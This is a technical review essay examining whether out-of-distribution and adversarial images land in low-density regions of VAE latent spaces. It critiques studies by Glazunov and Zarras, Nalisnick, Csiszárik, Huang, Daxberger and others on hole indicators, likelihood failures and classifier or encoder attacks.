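Glazunov and Zarras trained six VAEs on Fashion-MNIST to check whether continuity holes were responsible for their results. Each encoder had a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the decoders had constants of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. A lower constant forces the decoder's output to change more gradually. The outliers were MNIST digits, handwritten Japanese characters from KMNIST, and nearly white or nearly black images.

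Detection got worse as the decoder's Lipschitz constant fell. Glazunov and Zarras expected this, because smoothing removes continuity holes and should leave less for the indicator to measure. However, a smoother decoder reduces variation around every code, including those in the middle of the training data, so lower scores alone would not show where the outliers land.

ROC AUC depends only on how images rank, so it would not have fallen if smoothing had just halved every score. Smoothing must have narrowed the gap between outliers and inliers, as it would if the outliers had been in continuity holes.

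Poor reconstruction could have the same effect. When the encoder and decoder both have a constant of 1, the outputs for any two images, decoded from the centres of their clouds, can differ by at most 1 at each pixel. If that limit applies to the log-odds, the decoder could at most give a pixel a 38% chance of being white in one image and a 62% chance in another. A decoder with a constant of 10 could go from 0.7% to 99.3%. The smoothest models would therefore reconstruct even familiar clothing badly, and inliers would lose much of the accurate reconstruction that keeps their scores low.

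The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of density holes, since smoothing the decoder need not fill a gap between training codes. Glazunov and Zarras trained each model separately, so the arrangement of the training codes may have changed along with the decoder. Measuring reconstruction error and latent density in all six models would help separate these explanations.

### Brightening the images

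Glazunov and Zarras also tested whether limiting the encoder matters. They multiplied the pixel values of dark images by larger and larger factors and applied the hole indicator in both an ordinary VAE and a Lipschitz VAE.

| Brightness multiplier | Ordinary VAE | Lipschitz VAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 99.69 | 99.48 |
| 9 | 53.40 | 99.36 |
| 11 | 0 | 95.32 |
| 13 | 0 | 99.48 |
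| 15 | 0.03 | 95.70 |

The paper doesn't name the measure, but the numbers look like ROC AUC in percent. If so, a value of 0 means that every brightened image scored lower than every inlier.

This is the best evidence that limiting the encoder helps, because it compares the same score with and without the limit. But the limit helps only with extreme images. Up to a multiplier of 7, the ordinary VAE does just as well.

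The failures in the ordinary VAE count against the idea that the hole indicator measures latent density. Glazunov and Zarras say that an unconstrained encoder can put outliers anywhere, and that the indicator detects them when they fall in the same space as the inliers. By their explanation, it misses the brightest images because their codes lie outside that space. But latent density there is close to zero, so a direct density test would flag these images most strongly, whereas the hole indicator ranks them as the most ordinary.

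The width of the clouds could also explain the result. In a network with ReLU activations, outputs tend to grow in proportion to a large input, and log σ is one of the encoder's outputs. If brightening an image changed log σ from −1 to −10, the standard deviation would shrink from 0.37 to 0.00005. The sampled codes would almost coincide, and so would their log-likelihoods, wherever the cloud was. A Lipschitz limit on log σ would prevent most of this shrinkage. Glazunov and Zarras report neither the positions nor the widths of these clouds, so their test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

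### Do continuity holes lie in sparse regions?

Inferring low latent density from a high hole indicator requires assuming that the score detects continuity holes and that continuity holes are density holes. Glazunov and Zarras cite *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (Li, Peng and Lin, 2021) for the link between the two kinds of hole, but Li et al. argue only that density holes are continuity holes. In an appendix, they even sketch a continuity hole that the density-based score misses. The last sentence of their proof reverses the claim, apparently by mistake, since it contradicts that example.

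The proof doesn't establish the intended claim either. It applies the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, to squared distances, for which it can fail. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The proof also treats a limit on the distance between two decoded outputs as a limit on the distance between their codes. The claim is also false for the decoder described earlier, whose output changes at a constant rate.

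There is also a problem with the density-based score itself. As Li and colleagues write it, the score is the average of −log q(z|x) over training images. To get latent density, one has to average q(z|x) first and take the logarithm afterwards. The order matters a great deal in the one-dimensional example with clusters at −0.95 and +0.95:

| Code z | −log of latent density | Average of −log q(z|x) |
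|---|---|---|
| 0, between the clusters | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.95, centre of a cluster | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| 3, far outside both | 23.8 | 54.7 |

Higher values should indicate a hole. The gap correctly scores higher than the centre of a cluster in the second column, but it scores lower in the third. When all the clouds have the same width, the average of −log q(z|x) depends only on the distance from the overall mean of the training codes, so it can't detect a gap in the middle, and even a valid proof about this score would not prove anything about latent density.

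Li and colleagues found that continuity holes can be plentiful right beside training codes, which is more reason to doubt that these holes mark sparse regions. They trained five kinds of VAE on four collections of text, drew small cubes around a few training codes, and searched along straight paths inside each cube for places where a small step caused an unusually large change in the decoded sentence. In one run on Wikipedia sentences, the search found over 200 holes on 85 paths inside a cube about 0.1 wide, in a latent space more than 5 wide.

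Li and colleagues also concluded that the holes contain information from the training data, contrary to an earlier hypothesis by Xu and colleagues that they are vacant. Li's team measured the quality of the decoded sentences by perplexity, which is lower when a separate language model predicts the text better. For an ordinary VAE trained on Yelp reviews, average perplexity was 428 for codes in holes and 386 for codes next to them, compared with 18,241 for an untrained model.

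The results may not carry over to images. A decoder for text must choose between words, so its output can jump where an image decoder's would change gradually. Li and colleagues also used a standard outlier rule to define a hole relative to the other steps in the search. Such a rule can flag the largest changes even in a fairly smooth space.

*On the Low-density Latent Regions of VAE-based Language Models* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) uses "holes" to mean low-density regions, but the paper that Glazunov and Zarras cite uses it to mean discontinuities. For images, Glazunov and Zarras don't report the latent density at the codes that the hole indicator flags.

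## Where do out-of-distribution inputs land in an ordinary VAE?

Ordinary VAEs, whose encoders have no Lipschitz limit, place unfamiliar images differently depending on the datasets and on how the decoder models pixels. A VAE trained on photographs usually places house numbers closer to the prior than new photographs, while one trained on house numbers usually places photographs farther from the prior than new house numbers. Most studies of this measure position relative to the prior, but the hypothesis is about latent density.

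### The likelihood failure

Detection by likelihood can be worse than the near-chance results already described. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that generative models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than held-out images from the training dataset. The main experiments used Glow, a flow model. Flow models use an invertible function to turn an image into a code of the same size, so they can compute the image's likelihood exactly.

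They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Training images | New images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods is shifted upwards, so a few outliers don't explain the gap. Nalisnick's team saw the same pattern in VAEs and in PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN doesn't assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

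The size of the failure varies widely among VAEs. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) reports a ROC AUC of 8% for likelihood when the training set is CIFAR-10 and the outliers are SVHN. *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* (Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga, 2019) reports 19%, 25% or 59% on the same pair, depending on the decoder's noise model. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found the asymmetry reversed, with poor results when they trained their VAE on SVHN and decent ones when they trained it on CIFAR-10.

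### Why likelihood doesn't reveal position

The ELBO, the usual stand-in for a VAE's log-likelihood, has two terms. Only the KL term depends directly on where the encoder places an image in latent space, and it is usually much smaller than the reconstruction term. In some of the Fashion-MNIST models that Csiszárik's team trained, it made up roughly a twentieth of the total for new images of clothing. Suppose an encoder puts a digit in a remote region, which adds 20 nats to the KL term, but the decoder reconstructs the digit's large black background 100 nats better than it reconstructs a textured shirt. The digit still gets a higher estimated likelihood than the shirt.

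Csiszárik and colleagues separated the two effects by scoring images on the KL term alone. They also compared two noise models. A Bernoulli decoder gives each pixel a probability of being white, while a Gaussian decoder predicts a pixel value with normally distributed noise around it. The latent space had ten dimensions for greyscale images and 100 for colour ones, and each result is an average over five runs. "Letters" in the table means EMNIST-Letters, a dataset of handwritten letters.

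| Training images | Outliers | Likelihood, Bernoulli | Likelihood, Gaussian | KL term, Bernoulli | KL term, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 46 | 98 | 61 | 26 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 97 | 73 | 71 |
| Letters | MNIST | 58 | 67 | 37 | 36 |
| MNIST | Letters | 99 | 78 | 64 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59 | 25 | 29 | 25 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 51 | 92 | 87 | 74 |

*ROC AUC, in percent. For the KL term, a value above 50 means that outliers tend to lie farther from the prior than new images from the training dataset.*

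In the first row, switching from Bernoulli to Gaussian noise almost eliminates the likelihood failure, raising the ROC AUC from 46% to 98%. Yet the digits' clouds move closer to the prior, so nearly all of the improvement must come from reconstruction. The 98% therefore doesn't mean that the digits landed in a remote part of the latent space.

Flow models show a similar inconsistency. Glow's log-likelihood is the log prior density of the code plus a term for how much the model stretches the space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN codes have slightly lower prior density than CIFAR-10 codes, but the stretching term is large enough to give SVHN the higher likelihood. They then trained a version that stretches the space equally for every image, and SVHN still had the higher likelihood. In that version the difference can only come from the prior density, so SVHN codes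 must have higher prior density than CIFAR-10 codes, the reverse of the order under the first architecture.

### Closer to the prior, but perhaps still in a hole

Training pulls the latent distribution of every image the encoder sees toward the prior, and Csiszárik and colleagues suggest that the encoder may well place unfamiliar images near the prior too. This is roughly the opposite of the expectation that an unconstrained encoder will scatter outliers widely.

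Their measurements support this for some pairs. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, a random SVHN house number has a smaller KL term than a random new CIFAR-10 photograph in 71% to 75% of comparisons, so most house numbers are unlikely to land in the far tails. When SVHN is the training set, the photographs tend to lie farther out. With Gaussian noise, every pair in the table shows this reversal, and the visually simpler images are usually closer to the prior.

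The rows with SVHN as the training set may be less reliable. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) attributes misleading results on SVHN to a mismatch between the training and test distributions, so the held-out house numbers may not be truly in-distribution.

An image can have a smaller KL term than the training images because it has landed in a density hole, so a small KL term is not evidence against the hypothesis. In the earlier one-dimensional example, each training cloud has a KL term of 1.20 nats. An equally narrow cloud centred at 0, in the middle of a hole, has a KL term of only 0.75 nats.

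The width of the cloud matters too. When an image contains none of the features an encoder has learned, the encoder may return a cloud almost identical to the prior, with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 in every dimension. Codes drawn from this cloud are scattered like samples from the prior, including in any density holes. In the one-dimensional example, about 41% would have a lower latent density than 95% of inlier codes. With ten independent dimensions of that kind, the share would be roughly 90%. A real VAE may match its prior much better, which would make the share far lower. The KL term alone therefore can't determine whether out-of-distribution inputs land in low-density regions.

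Csiszárik's team also showed that a designer can choose where outliers go. They trained the encoder to send a second set of images, the negative samples, to a different normal distribution, centred at 8 in every coordinate for greyscale images. In ten dimensions this centre is about 25 from the origin, which puts it in the tails rather than in a density hole. The KL term separated MNIST digits from clothing perfectly when the negative samples were handwritten letters, but the ROC AUC was only 56% when they were random noise. A VAE trained on letters, with clothing as negative samples, still couldn't separate digits from letters (45% with Bernoulli noise and 43% with Gaussian). The encoder had learned to send away inputs that resembled its negative samples, but not all unfamiliar inputs.

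### Four combinations of code and reconstruction

Huang and colleagues divide outliers into four cases, based on whether the outlier's code overlaps with the inliers' codes and whether the decoder reconstructs the outlier well. In the hypothetical examples here, a VAE trained on clothing receives a digit.

| Case | Code | Reconstruction | Example | What could reveal the digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
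| 1 | Among inlier codes | Good | A 1 lands beside a pair of narrow trousers, and the decoder draws both accurately | Neither position nor reconstruction error |
| 2 | Away from inlier codes | Good | A 7 lands in an empty region where the decoder happens to draw a passable 7 | Position |
| 3 | Among inlier codes | Poor | A 1 lands on a trouser code and the decoder draws trousers | Reconstruction error |
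| 4 | Away from inlier codes | Poor | An 8 lands in an empty region and the decoder draws a blur | Either |

Cases 2 and 4 fit the hypothesis, while cases 1 and 3 contradict it. A detector that relies on reconstruction error catches both cases 3 and 4, so its success doesn't show whether the codes lie in low-density regions.

Huang's team prove that a well-behaved VAE can't produce case 1 for images that differ enough from the inliers. The idea is that a smooth decoder can't draw two very different pictures from nearly the same code. Suppose an outlier differs from a certain inlier by at least D, the decoder reconstructs that inlier with an error of at most e, and the decoder has Lipschitz constant L. If the two codes are δ apart, the two reconstructions differ by at most Lδ. By the triangle inequality, the outlier's reconstruction error is then at least

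D − e − Lδ

With D = 10, e = 1, L = 2 and δ = 1, the outlier's reconstruction error is at least 7, while the inlier's is at most 1. An outlier must therefore have a distant code or a poor reconstruction, unless the decoder is very steep. In case 1, the decoder must change sharply between neighbouring codes, which is a continuity hole in a crowded region.

The theorem allows either outcome, so it doesn't guarantee that codes will be separate. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the constants are hard to check in a real network.

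To show the cases in real data, they plotted histograms of each image's reconstruction error and its code's distance from the origin, using a VAE with 100 latent dimensions trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on SVHN house numbers. On both measures, some house numbers overlap with the photographs and others don't. The ELBO separates the two datasets less clearly than either measure, because an unusual value of one of its two terms can cancel an unusual value of the other.

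These histograms don't show how many house numbers fall into each case, since that would require plotting both measures together. "Overlap" also means only that the codes lie at similar distances from the origin. Two codes on opposite sides of the typical set are equally far from the origin, and so is a code in a density hole on that shell. Distance can therefore show whether an image falls inside or outside the shell, but not whether it has any neighbours there.

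Huang's team built a detector from three numbers per image: the reconstruction error, the length of the vector of means and the length of the vector of standard deviations. They then used COPOD, a standard outlier-detection method, to learn which combinations of these numbers are common among the training images.

| Training images | Outliers | ELBO | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8 | 99 |
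| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99 | 99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 87 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 54 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, flipped left to right | 50 | 53 |

*ROC AUC, in percent. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes.*

The combined score works extremely well on pairs of very different datasets and hardly at all on similar ones. Because it mixes position, width and reconstruction error, the 99% on SVHN doesn't show that the house numbers have distant codes. Huang and colleagues also changed the training objective to concentrate the inliers' codes more tightly around a shell, so their VAE isn't entirely ordinary.

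### Replacing the prior with the aggregated posterior

A more direct approach is to compare an image's cloud with the training codes instead of the prior. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, train a VAE in the usual way and then fit a second model to the aggregated posterior. When they score a new image, they use this fitted distribution, q̂(z), in place of the prior:

score(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL[q(z|x) ‖ q̂(z)]

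The encoder and decoder stay the same, but the KL term is now small when the encoder's distribution for an input lies among the training codes and large when it lies in a hole or in the tails.

Measuring the KL term against the aggregated posterior reverses the order of the two clouds in the one-dimensional example. The cloud in the hole now has a KL term of 3.08 nats, and a training cloud has 0.69. If outliers land in density holes, using the aggregated posterior should improve detection.

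Li, Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by averaging the ELBO over a dataset. Part of this average is the mismatch between the dataset's codes and the prior. They argue that a broad normal prior covers the codes of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which makes the mismatch too small for outliers and too large for inliers.

Their evidence includes a t-SNE plot of codes from a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points on a page while trying to keep near neighbours together. The codes for MNIST digits are clearly distinct from the clothing codes, but much less distinct from random samples from the prior. Density holes would produce this pattern, in which the prior reaches the digits' region but the clothing codes mostly don't. A plot made with UMAP, a related method, looks similar.

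However, a t-SNE plot is weak evidence about density. t-SNE separates two groups when most points have nearest neighbours from their own group. If thousands of digits had almost identical codes, they would be each other's nearest neighbours and form a separate cluster, even in a region where clothing codes were as dense as usual. The plot shows that the two sets of codes are distinguishable, but not that clothing codes are sparse where the digits are, which the hypothesis also requires.

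The new score doesn't test latent density alone either, because it keeps the reconstruction term. Li, Wang and colleagues add a second correction for differences in image complexity and report that the two together work better than either alone. Correcting the latent mismatch therefore didn't fully fix the likelihood failure.

The approach has since been extended to other kinds of data. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) describes holes in the aggregated posterior as a problem for VAEs that monitor streams of measurements. It proposes either learning a more flexible prior along with the VAE or estimating the density of the training codes separately and computing the anomaly score from that estimate. For images, the evidence on where inputs land in latent space comes from pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels, so it may not apply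 to medical scans or other large images.

### Rival explanations

If outliers don't land in sparse regions of the latent space, something else must explain why likelihood fails to detect them while other scores succeed. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which have different implications for where outliers land.

One possible explanation for outliers' high likelihoods is typicality. An outlier might lie nearer to a peak in density than any training image does, just as a code at the origin is unusual despite its high prior density. The equivalent in latent space would be a code closer to the origin than the typical set, which is consistent with the small KL terms for SVHN. Nalisnick's team later proposed flagging an image if its log-likelihood is far above or below the training average. When Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato applied this test to single images, its ROC AUC was 48.2%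 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 39.5% for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Nalisnick's team had mainly intended the test for batches of images. It also can't detect an outlier whose likelihood is average, wherever its code lies.

Another explanation is that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. Suppose a model treats 100 values as independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Data that match this distribution have an average log-likelihood of −141.9 nats. Data with the same means but half the standard deviation average −104.4, a higher likelihood, even though the model was never trained on such data. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the failure in their constant-stretching flow to this kind of difference in variance, together with the model's curvature. Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor to estimate complexity and correct the likelihood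 for it. This explanation doesn't require outliers to lie in any particular part of the latent space. If simple images also activate fewer of the encoder's features, they should lie closer to the prior than complex ones, as most of Csiszárik's results suggest.

Havtorn and colleagues blame features that different datasets share. Photographs and house numbers both contain edges, smooth patches and gradients, so a decoder that has learned to produce these can reconstruct either. They used hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes. The lower layers hold local detail, while the upper ones hold more of the overall content. Their score compares the usual likelihood with one in which the model has to predict the lower codes from the upper ones. An image gets a high score if the model can rebuild it only when the lower codes are inferred from the image itself. In Huang and colleagues'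 comparison, this approach reaches 89% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 98% on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. If the explanation is right, an outlier's lower codes should overlap with those of inliers, while its upper codes may not. Whether an outlier lies in a sparse region would then depend on the layer.

Finally, a model may give very high density to a region of image space so small that it contains almost no probability. Huang's team include such regions in their account of how VAEs fail. Samples from the model would almost never fall there, but an unfamiliar image could. Because this explanation concerns the density of images, their codes could be in crowded or empty parts of the latent space. A search for low latent density would miss the images whose codes were among the training codes.

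### Disagreement between Bayesian VAEs

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that many models could explain the same training data, and that these models should agree about familiar images and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Their Bayesian VAE therefore consists of M sets of network weights, sampled by SGHMC, so it does not rely on where any single model places an input's code.

To score an image, they compute its likelihood under each set of weights and divide by the total, which gives M shares w₁ to w_M that add up to 1. The score is

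D = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_M²)

If all the models give the image the same likelihood, D equals M. If one model's likelihood is much higher than the rest, D is close to 1, and the image counts as an outlier. The score is very sensitive to differences in likelihood. With two models, D is 1.89 when their log-likelihoods differ by 0.5 nats and 1.01 when they differ by 5 nats.

One of the two versions tested has a single encoder shared by all the decoders. The other also samples encoders, because a single encoder can assign wrong codes to unfamiliar images with high confidence.

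| Score | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Eight clothing classes vs the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 55.7 | 57.4 | 56.5 |
| Disagreement, one encoder | 90.4 | 80.7 | 69.3 |
| Disagreement, several encoders | 92.1 | 81.4 | 68.3 |

*ROC AUC, in percent. The training dataset comes first. The last column averages five choices of held-out classes.*

The disagreement score detects outliers better than likelihood in every column, though its advantage is much smaller for unfamiliar types of clothing. Sampling the encoder helps slightly when the outliers are very different from the training images and hurts slightly when they are similar. Like the hole indicator, the score measures variation in likelihood, so these results don't show where the outliers' codes land in latent space.

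In a separate experiment, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato did compare disagreement with latent density. They trained the one-encoder version on Fashion-MNIST and drew 10,000 random codes. No dataset labels codes as out-of-distribution, so they made their own labels. They decoded each code into 32 images, ran five clothing classifiers on them and measured how much the classifiers disagreed. They labelled the half of the codes with the least classifier disagreement as inliers and the rest as outliers.

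They then tried to recover these labels with three scores: the average disagreement between the VAE's decoders, the distance from the prior's typical set, and the aggregated posterior density computed from the 100 nearest training codes. Decoder disagreement did significantly better than the other two.

This result is only weak evidence against latent density because the test codes were extreme. They came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 in every coordinate, against 1 for the prior, so a typical test code was about 100 times as far from the origin as a typical sample from the prior. Practically every test code would be in the far tails, including those that counted as inliers, so the experiment barely tested the density holes between training codes. It also used random codes, whereas the hypothesis concerns the codes that an encoder gives to real images.

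## Do adversarial inputs land in the same places?

Adversarial inputs don't all land in one kind of place. Strong attacks on a classifier do seem to push an image's code away from the training codes, but an attacker can also find adversarial inputs among pictures that the data source could easily have produced. Three kinds of attack need separate treatment:

- **Classifier attacks** alter pixels to fool a separate classifier. The VAE plays no part in the attack and encodes the altered picture afterwards.
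- **Encoder attacks** alter pixels to make the VAE's own encoder return a very different code.
- **Decoded attacks** change a code and then decode it into a picture that a classifier gets wrong.

An attack on a classifier moves the input's latent code only as a side effect. An attack on the encoder is designed to move the code, and in a decoded attack the attacker chooses it directly.

Whether a picture is adversarial depends partly on the classifier, which has no effect on the picture's latent code in the VAE. If engineers retrained a classifier to recognise an altered picture of a cat, the picture would no longer be adversarial for that classifier, but its latent density would stay the same. Latent density can therefore reveal an attack only through some trace in the picture, such as unusual noise.

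### Classifier attacks

Glazunov tested whether the hole indicator detects three standard classifier attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the classifier's loss at x)

It then clips the result to the allowed pixel range. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a few influential pixels. The VAE was trained on the same dataset as the classifier, without any attacked images.

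| Inliers | FGSM | CW | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00 (0.00) | 92.24 (11.72) | 93.01 (10.16) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.49 (5.47) | 95.01 (10.94) | 83.97 (16.66) |
| SVHN | 86.74 (24.13) | 77.35 (56.21) | 82.75 (17.28) |

*ROC AUC for the hole indicator, with FPR80 in brackets, both in percent.*

Detection is good on the greyscale datasets and weaker on SVHN, where catching 80% of the CW attacks would also mean falsely flagging more than half of the ordinary house-number images.

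Glazunov attributes the differences to the size of the changes each attack makes. FGSM is designed for speed, so it makes large changes, while CW makes the smallest and JSMA falls in between. The SVHN results fit this order, and the MNIST results fit it narrowly. But on Fashion-MNIST, JSMA is the hardest attack to detect, 11 points behind CW.

He concludes that the attacked images land in holes "since they are detected based on the results of the hole indicator". This assumes what the experiment needed to show, because the indicator can rise while the code stays put. Suppose an attack raises 300 black background pixels by 0.3 and leaves the image's cloud exactly where it was. If moving the code by one standard deviation raises the decoder's log-odds of white by 0.2 at each of those pixels, the attack changes the effect of that movement on the log-likelihood by

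300 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 18 nats

That could turn a low score into a high one with no change in latent density. Harmless random noise of the same size would have been a useful comparison. If it raised the indicator just as much, the scores would reflect the noise rather than anything specific to adversarial inputs.

The stated strength of the FGSM attack, ε = 3, is also a problem because Glazunov scales pixel values to between 0 and 1. A step of 3 would turn almost every pixel pure black or pure white and erase the original picture. Other results in the same chapter use 0.1 and 0.3, so 3 may be a misprint for 0.3. If it isn't, the perfect score on MNIST shows only that the VAE can separate digits from black-and-white patterns.

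According to a note, the chapter had not yet been submitted to a journal when Glazunov defended the dissertation in February 2025. No journal version seems to have appeared since.

### Distance against attack strength

Only one of Glazunov's adversarial experiments measures where the codes are in latent space. He trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST with a prior made of several normal distributions instead of one, so that the training codes formed clusters with known centres. He then attacked the images with FGSM at strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and plotted the distance from each code to the nearest cluster centre.

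The distances grow with the strength of the attack. The plots' horizontal axis ends at 3 for an attack strength of 0.1, at 8 for 0.3 and at 10 for 0.5. The adversarial codes probably account for the longer axes, because the other inputs plotted (inliers, outliers, and plain white and black images) don't depend on attack strength. Glazunov compares weak attacks to outliers that resemble the training data, and strong attacks to outliers that are very different from it.

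This is better evidence than the detection scores, because it concerns the codes themselves. But distance from a cluster's centre isn't the same as density, because clusters differ in width. In ten dimensions, codes are typically about 2.2 from the centre of a cluster with a standard deviation of 0.7 per coordinate, and about 1.3 from the centre if the standard deviation is 0.4. A code 2 units from the centre would therefore be ordinary in the wider cluster but remote in the narrower one. Differences in width are less likely to explain the largest distances, and the strongest attacks probably do reach regions of low latent density.

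The adversarial inputs may be reaching the tails rather than the holes between clusters. Glazunov says the most damaging attacks move away from the region that the training codes occupy. A code midway between two clusters is at most half the distance between their centres from the nearest centre, so a large enough distance would rule out that gap. He doesn't report the spacing of the centres, which would help settle the question. His prior also complicates the definition of a density hole, since a prior with several peaks can itself have low density between the clusters. An empty gap there would have low latent density, but the prior wouldn't lead us to expect codes in it.

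The VAE in this experiment had no Lipschitz limit on its encoder, unlike the models in his main hole-indicator tests. A limit would restrict how far a given attack could move the code, so the distances may not carry over to those models. The drift is clearest for the strongest attacks, which are also the easiest to see. A change of 0.5 can turn a black background mid-grey, which a person would notice immediately.

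### Encoder attacks

To attack the VAE itself, Glazunov searched for small pixel changes that maximise the difference between the encoder's outputs for the altered and original pictures. He measured this difference with a symmetric KL divergence, which combines the divergences in both directions. The hole indicator detected these attacks with a ROC AUC of 97.89% on MNIST and 93.40% on Fashion-MNIST, and an FPR80 of about 9% on both.

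These attacks aim to change the image's cloud, but their objective doesn't favour sparse regions. If the clouds before and after the attack have the same width, the symmetric divergence grows with the square of the distance between their centres. In the earlier one-dimensional example, moving a code from 0.95 to the middle of the hole at 0 gives a squared distance of 0.90, while moving it to the centre of the other cluster at −0.95 gives 3.61. An attacker who can change the picture enough to reach the other cluster therefore gets four times as much divergence by crossing the hole as by stopping in the middle of it.

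The attacker can also succeed without moving the centre. Shrinking a cloud's standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.1 increases the divergence as much as moving its centre by 0.57 without changing its width.

Poor reconstruction could also explain the high detection scores, because it can raise the indicator even in a crowded region. If an attacked 7 still looks like a 7 but its code now belongs to a 1, the decoder outputs the wrong digit. Glazunov found that reconstruction was poor when he compared attacked MNIST digits with their reconstructions using multi-scale structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. The average was 0.43 for encoder attacks of strength 0.1 and 0.25 for strength 0.3.

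Glazunov then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method, to search for codes that fit the attacked picture better. For the encoder attacks of strength 0.1, similarity rose from 0.43 to 0.85, so the altered digit evidently still had a suitable code that the encoder had failed to return. For FGSM attacks of the same strength on a classifier, similarity fell from 0.43 to 0.34. He uses this contrast to separate encoder attacks from other problematic inputs.

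He also infers that the codes of classifier attacks are stuck in holes from which HMC can't return them to regions of high probability. But HMC searches for codes with a high value of p(x|z)p(z), which depends on the picture and the prior, not on latent density. It could fail because the code is remote, or equally because no other code is much better and the mismatch comes from noise that the decoder can't reproduce from any code.

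### Improbable pixels and ordinary codes

There is good evidence that classifier attacks produce improbable images. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained PixelCNN, the pixel-by-pixel model introduced earlier, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They then attacked an image classifier with FGSM, CW and two other methods, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. PixelCNN gave the altered photographs systematically lower likelihoods, even though it was trained without any information about the attacks or the classifier.

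To turn likelihood into a test, they ranked each new image among the N training images. If T training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

An image less likely than every training image gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(N + 1). The p-values of unaltered test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the model generalises. The p-values of attacked images were spread unevenly, most clearly for attacks that made larger changes.

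Song and colleagues conclude that adversarial images mostly lie in low-probability regions of the training distribution. They point out that an image made to fool one classifier often fools others, which suggests that adversarial images share a property that doesn't depend on the classifier. Their defence moves a suspicious image towards more probable pixel values before classifying it. However, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that cut accuracy under this defence to 9%.

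Their result concerns the density of images, which can fall enormously while the latent code hardly changes. If faint noise makes each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph 0.1 bits harder to predict, the likelihood of the whole image falls by a factor of about 10⁹². But a VAE's encoder reduces the photograph to a few dozen means and standard deviations. Much of the noise can cancel out in the process, so the altered photograph's code can stay close to the original's.

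Random noise also lowered the likelihood in Song's experiment, although it had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. This suggests that PixelCNN assigned lower likelihood to unusual texture, whether or not the texture fooled the classifier. The result also fits the earlier explanation that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is, since noise makes a photograph more complex.

A VAE's likelihood may not reveal the attack. Glazunov gives FGSM-altered MNIST digits as an example of an ordinary VAE's overconfidence, its tendency to assign too high a likelihood to problematic inputs. So the same kind of attack can produce inputs that have a low likelihood under a PixelCNN but not under a VAE.

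### Leaving the data manifold

Natural images can be treated as a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the much larger space of all pixel combinations. A VAE's decoder approximates this surface, since varying the latent code traces out a surface of decoded images. An image can be unusual because it lies off the surface or because it lies on a part of the surface where training images are rare, but only the second necessarily means low latent density.

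Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested which of these applies to ordinary classifier attacks. They needed a manifold they knew exactly, so they generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and other distortions. For each attacked image, they searched for the nearest image the generator could have produced.

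The point on the manifold nearest to the attacked image was almost always the original image. The distance from the attacked image to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the attack, which means the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues got the same result from a cruder test on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, in which they approximated the manifold around each image by its 50 nearest neighbours.

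Leaving the data manifold doesn't by itself put an image's code in a hole in latent space. If an encoder chose the code whose decoded picture was closest to the input, these attacked images would get the codes of the originals. They would have ordinary latent density even though they were far from any natural image in pixel space. Real encoders don't perform that search, and an attack can push their outputs elsewhere, as Glazunov's distance plots suggest.

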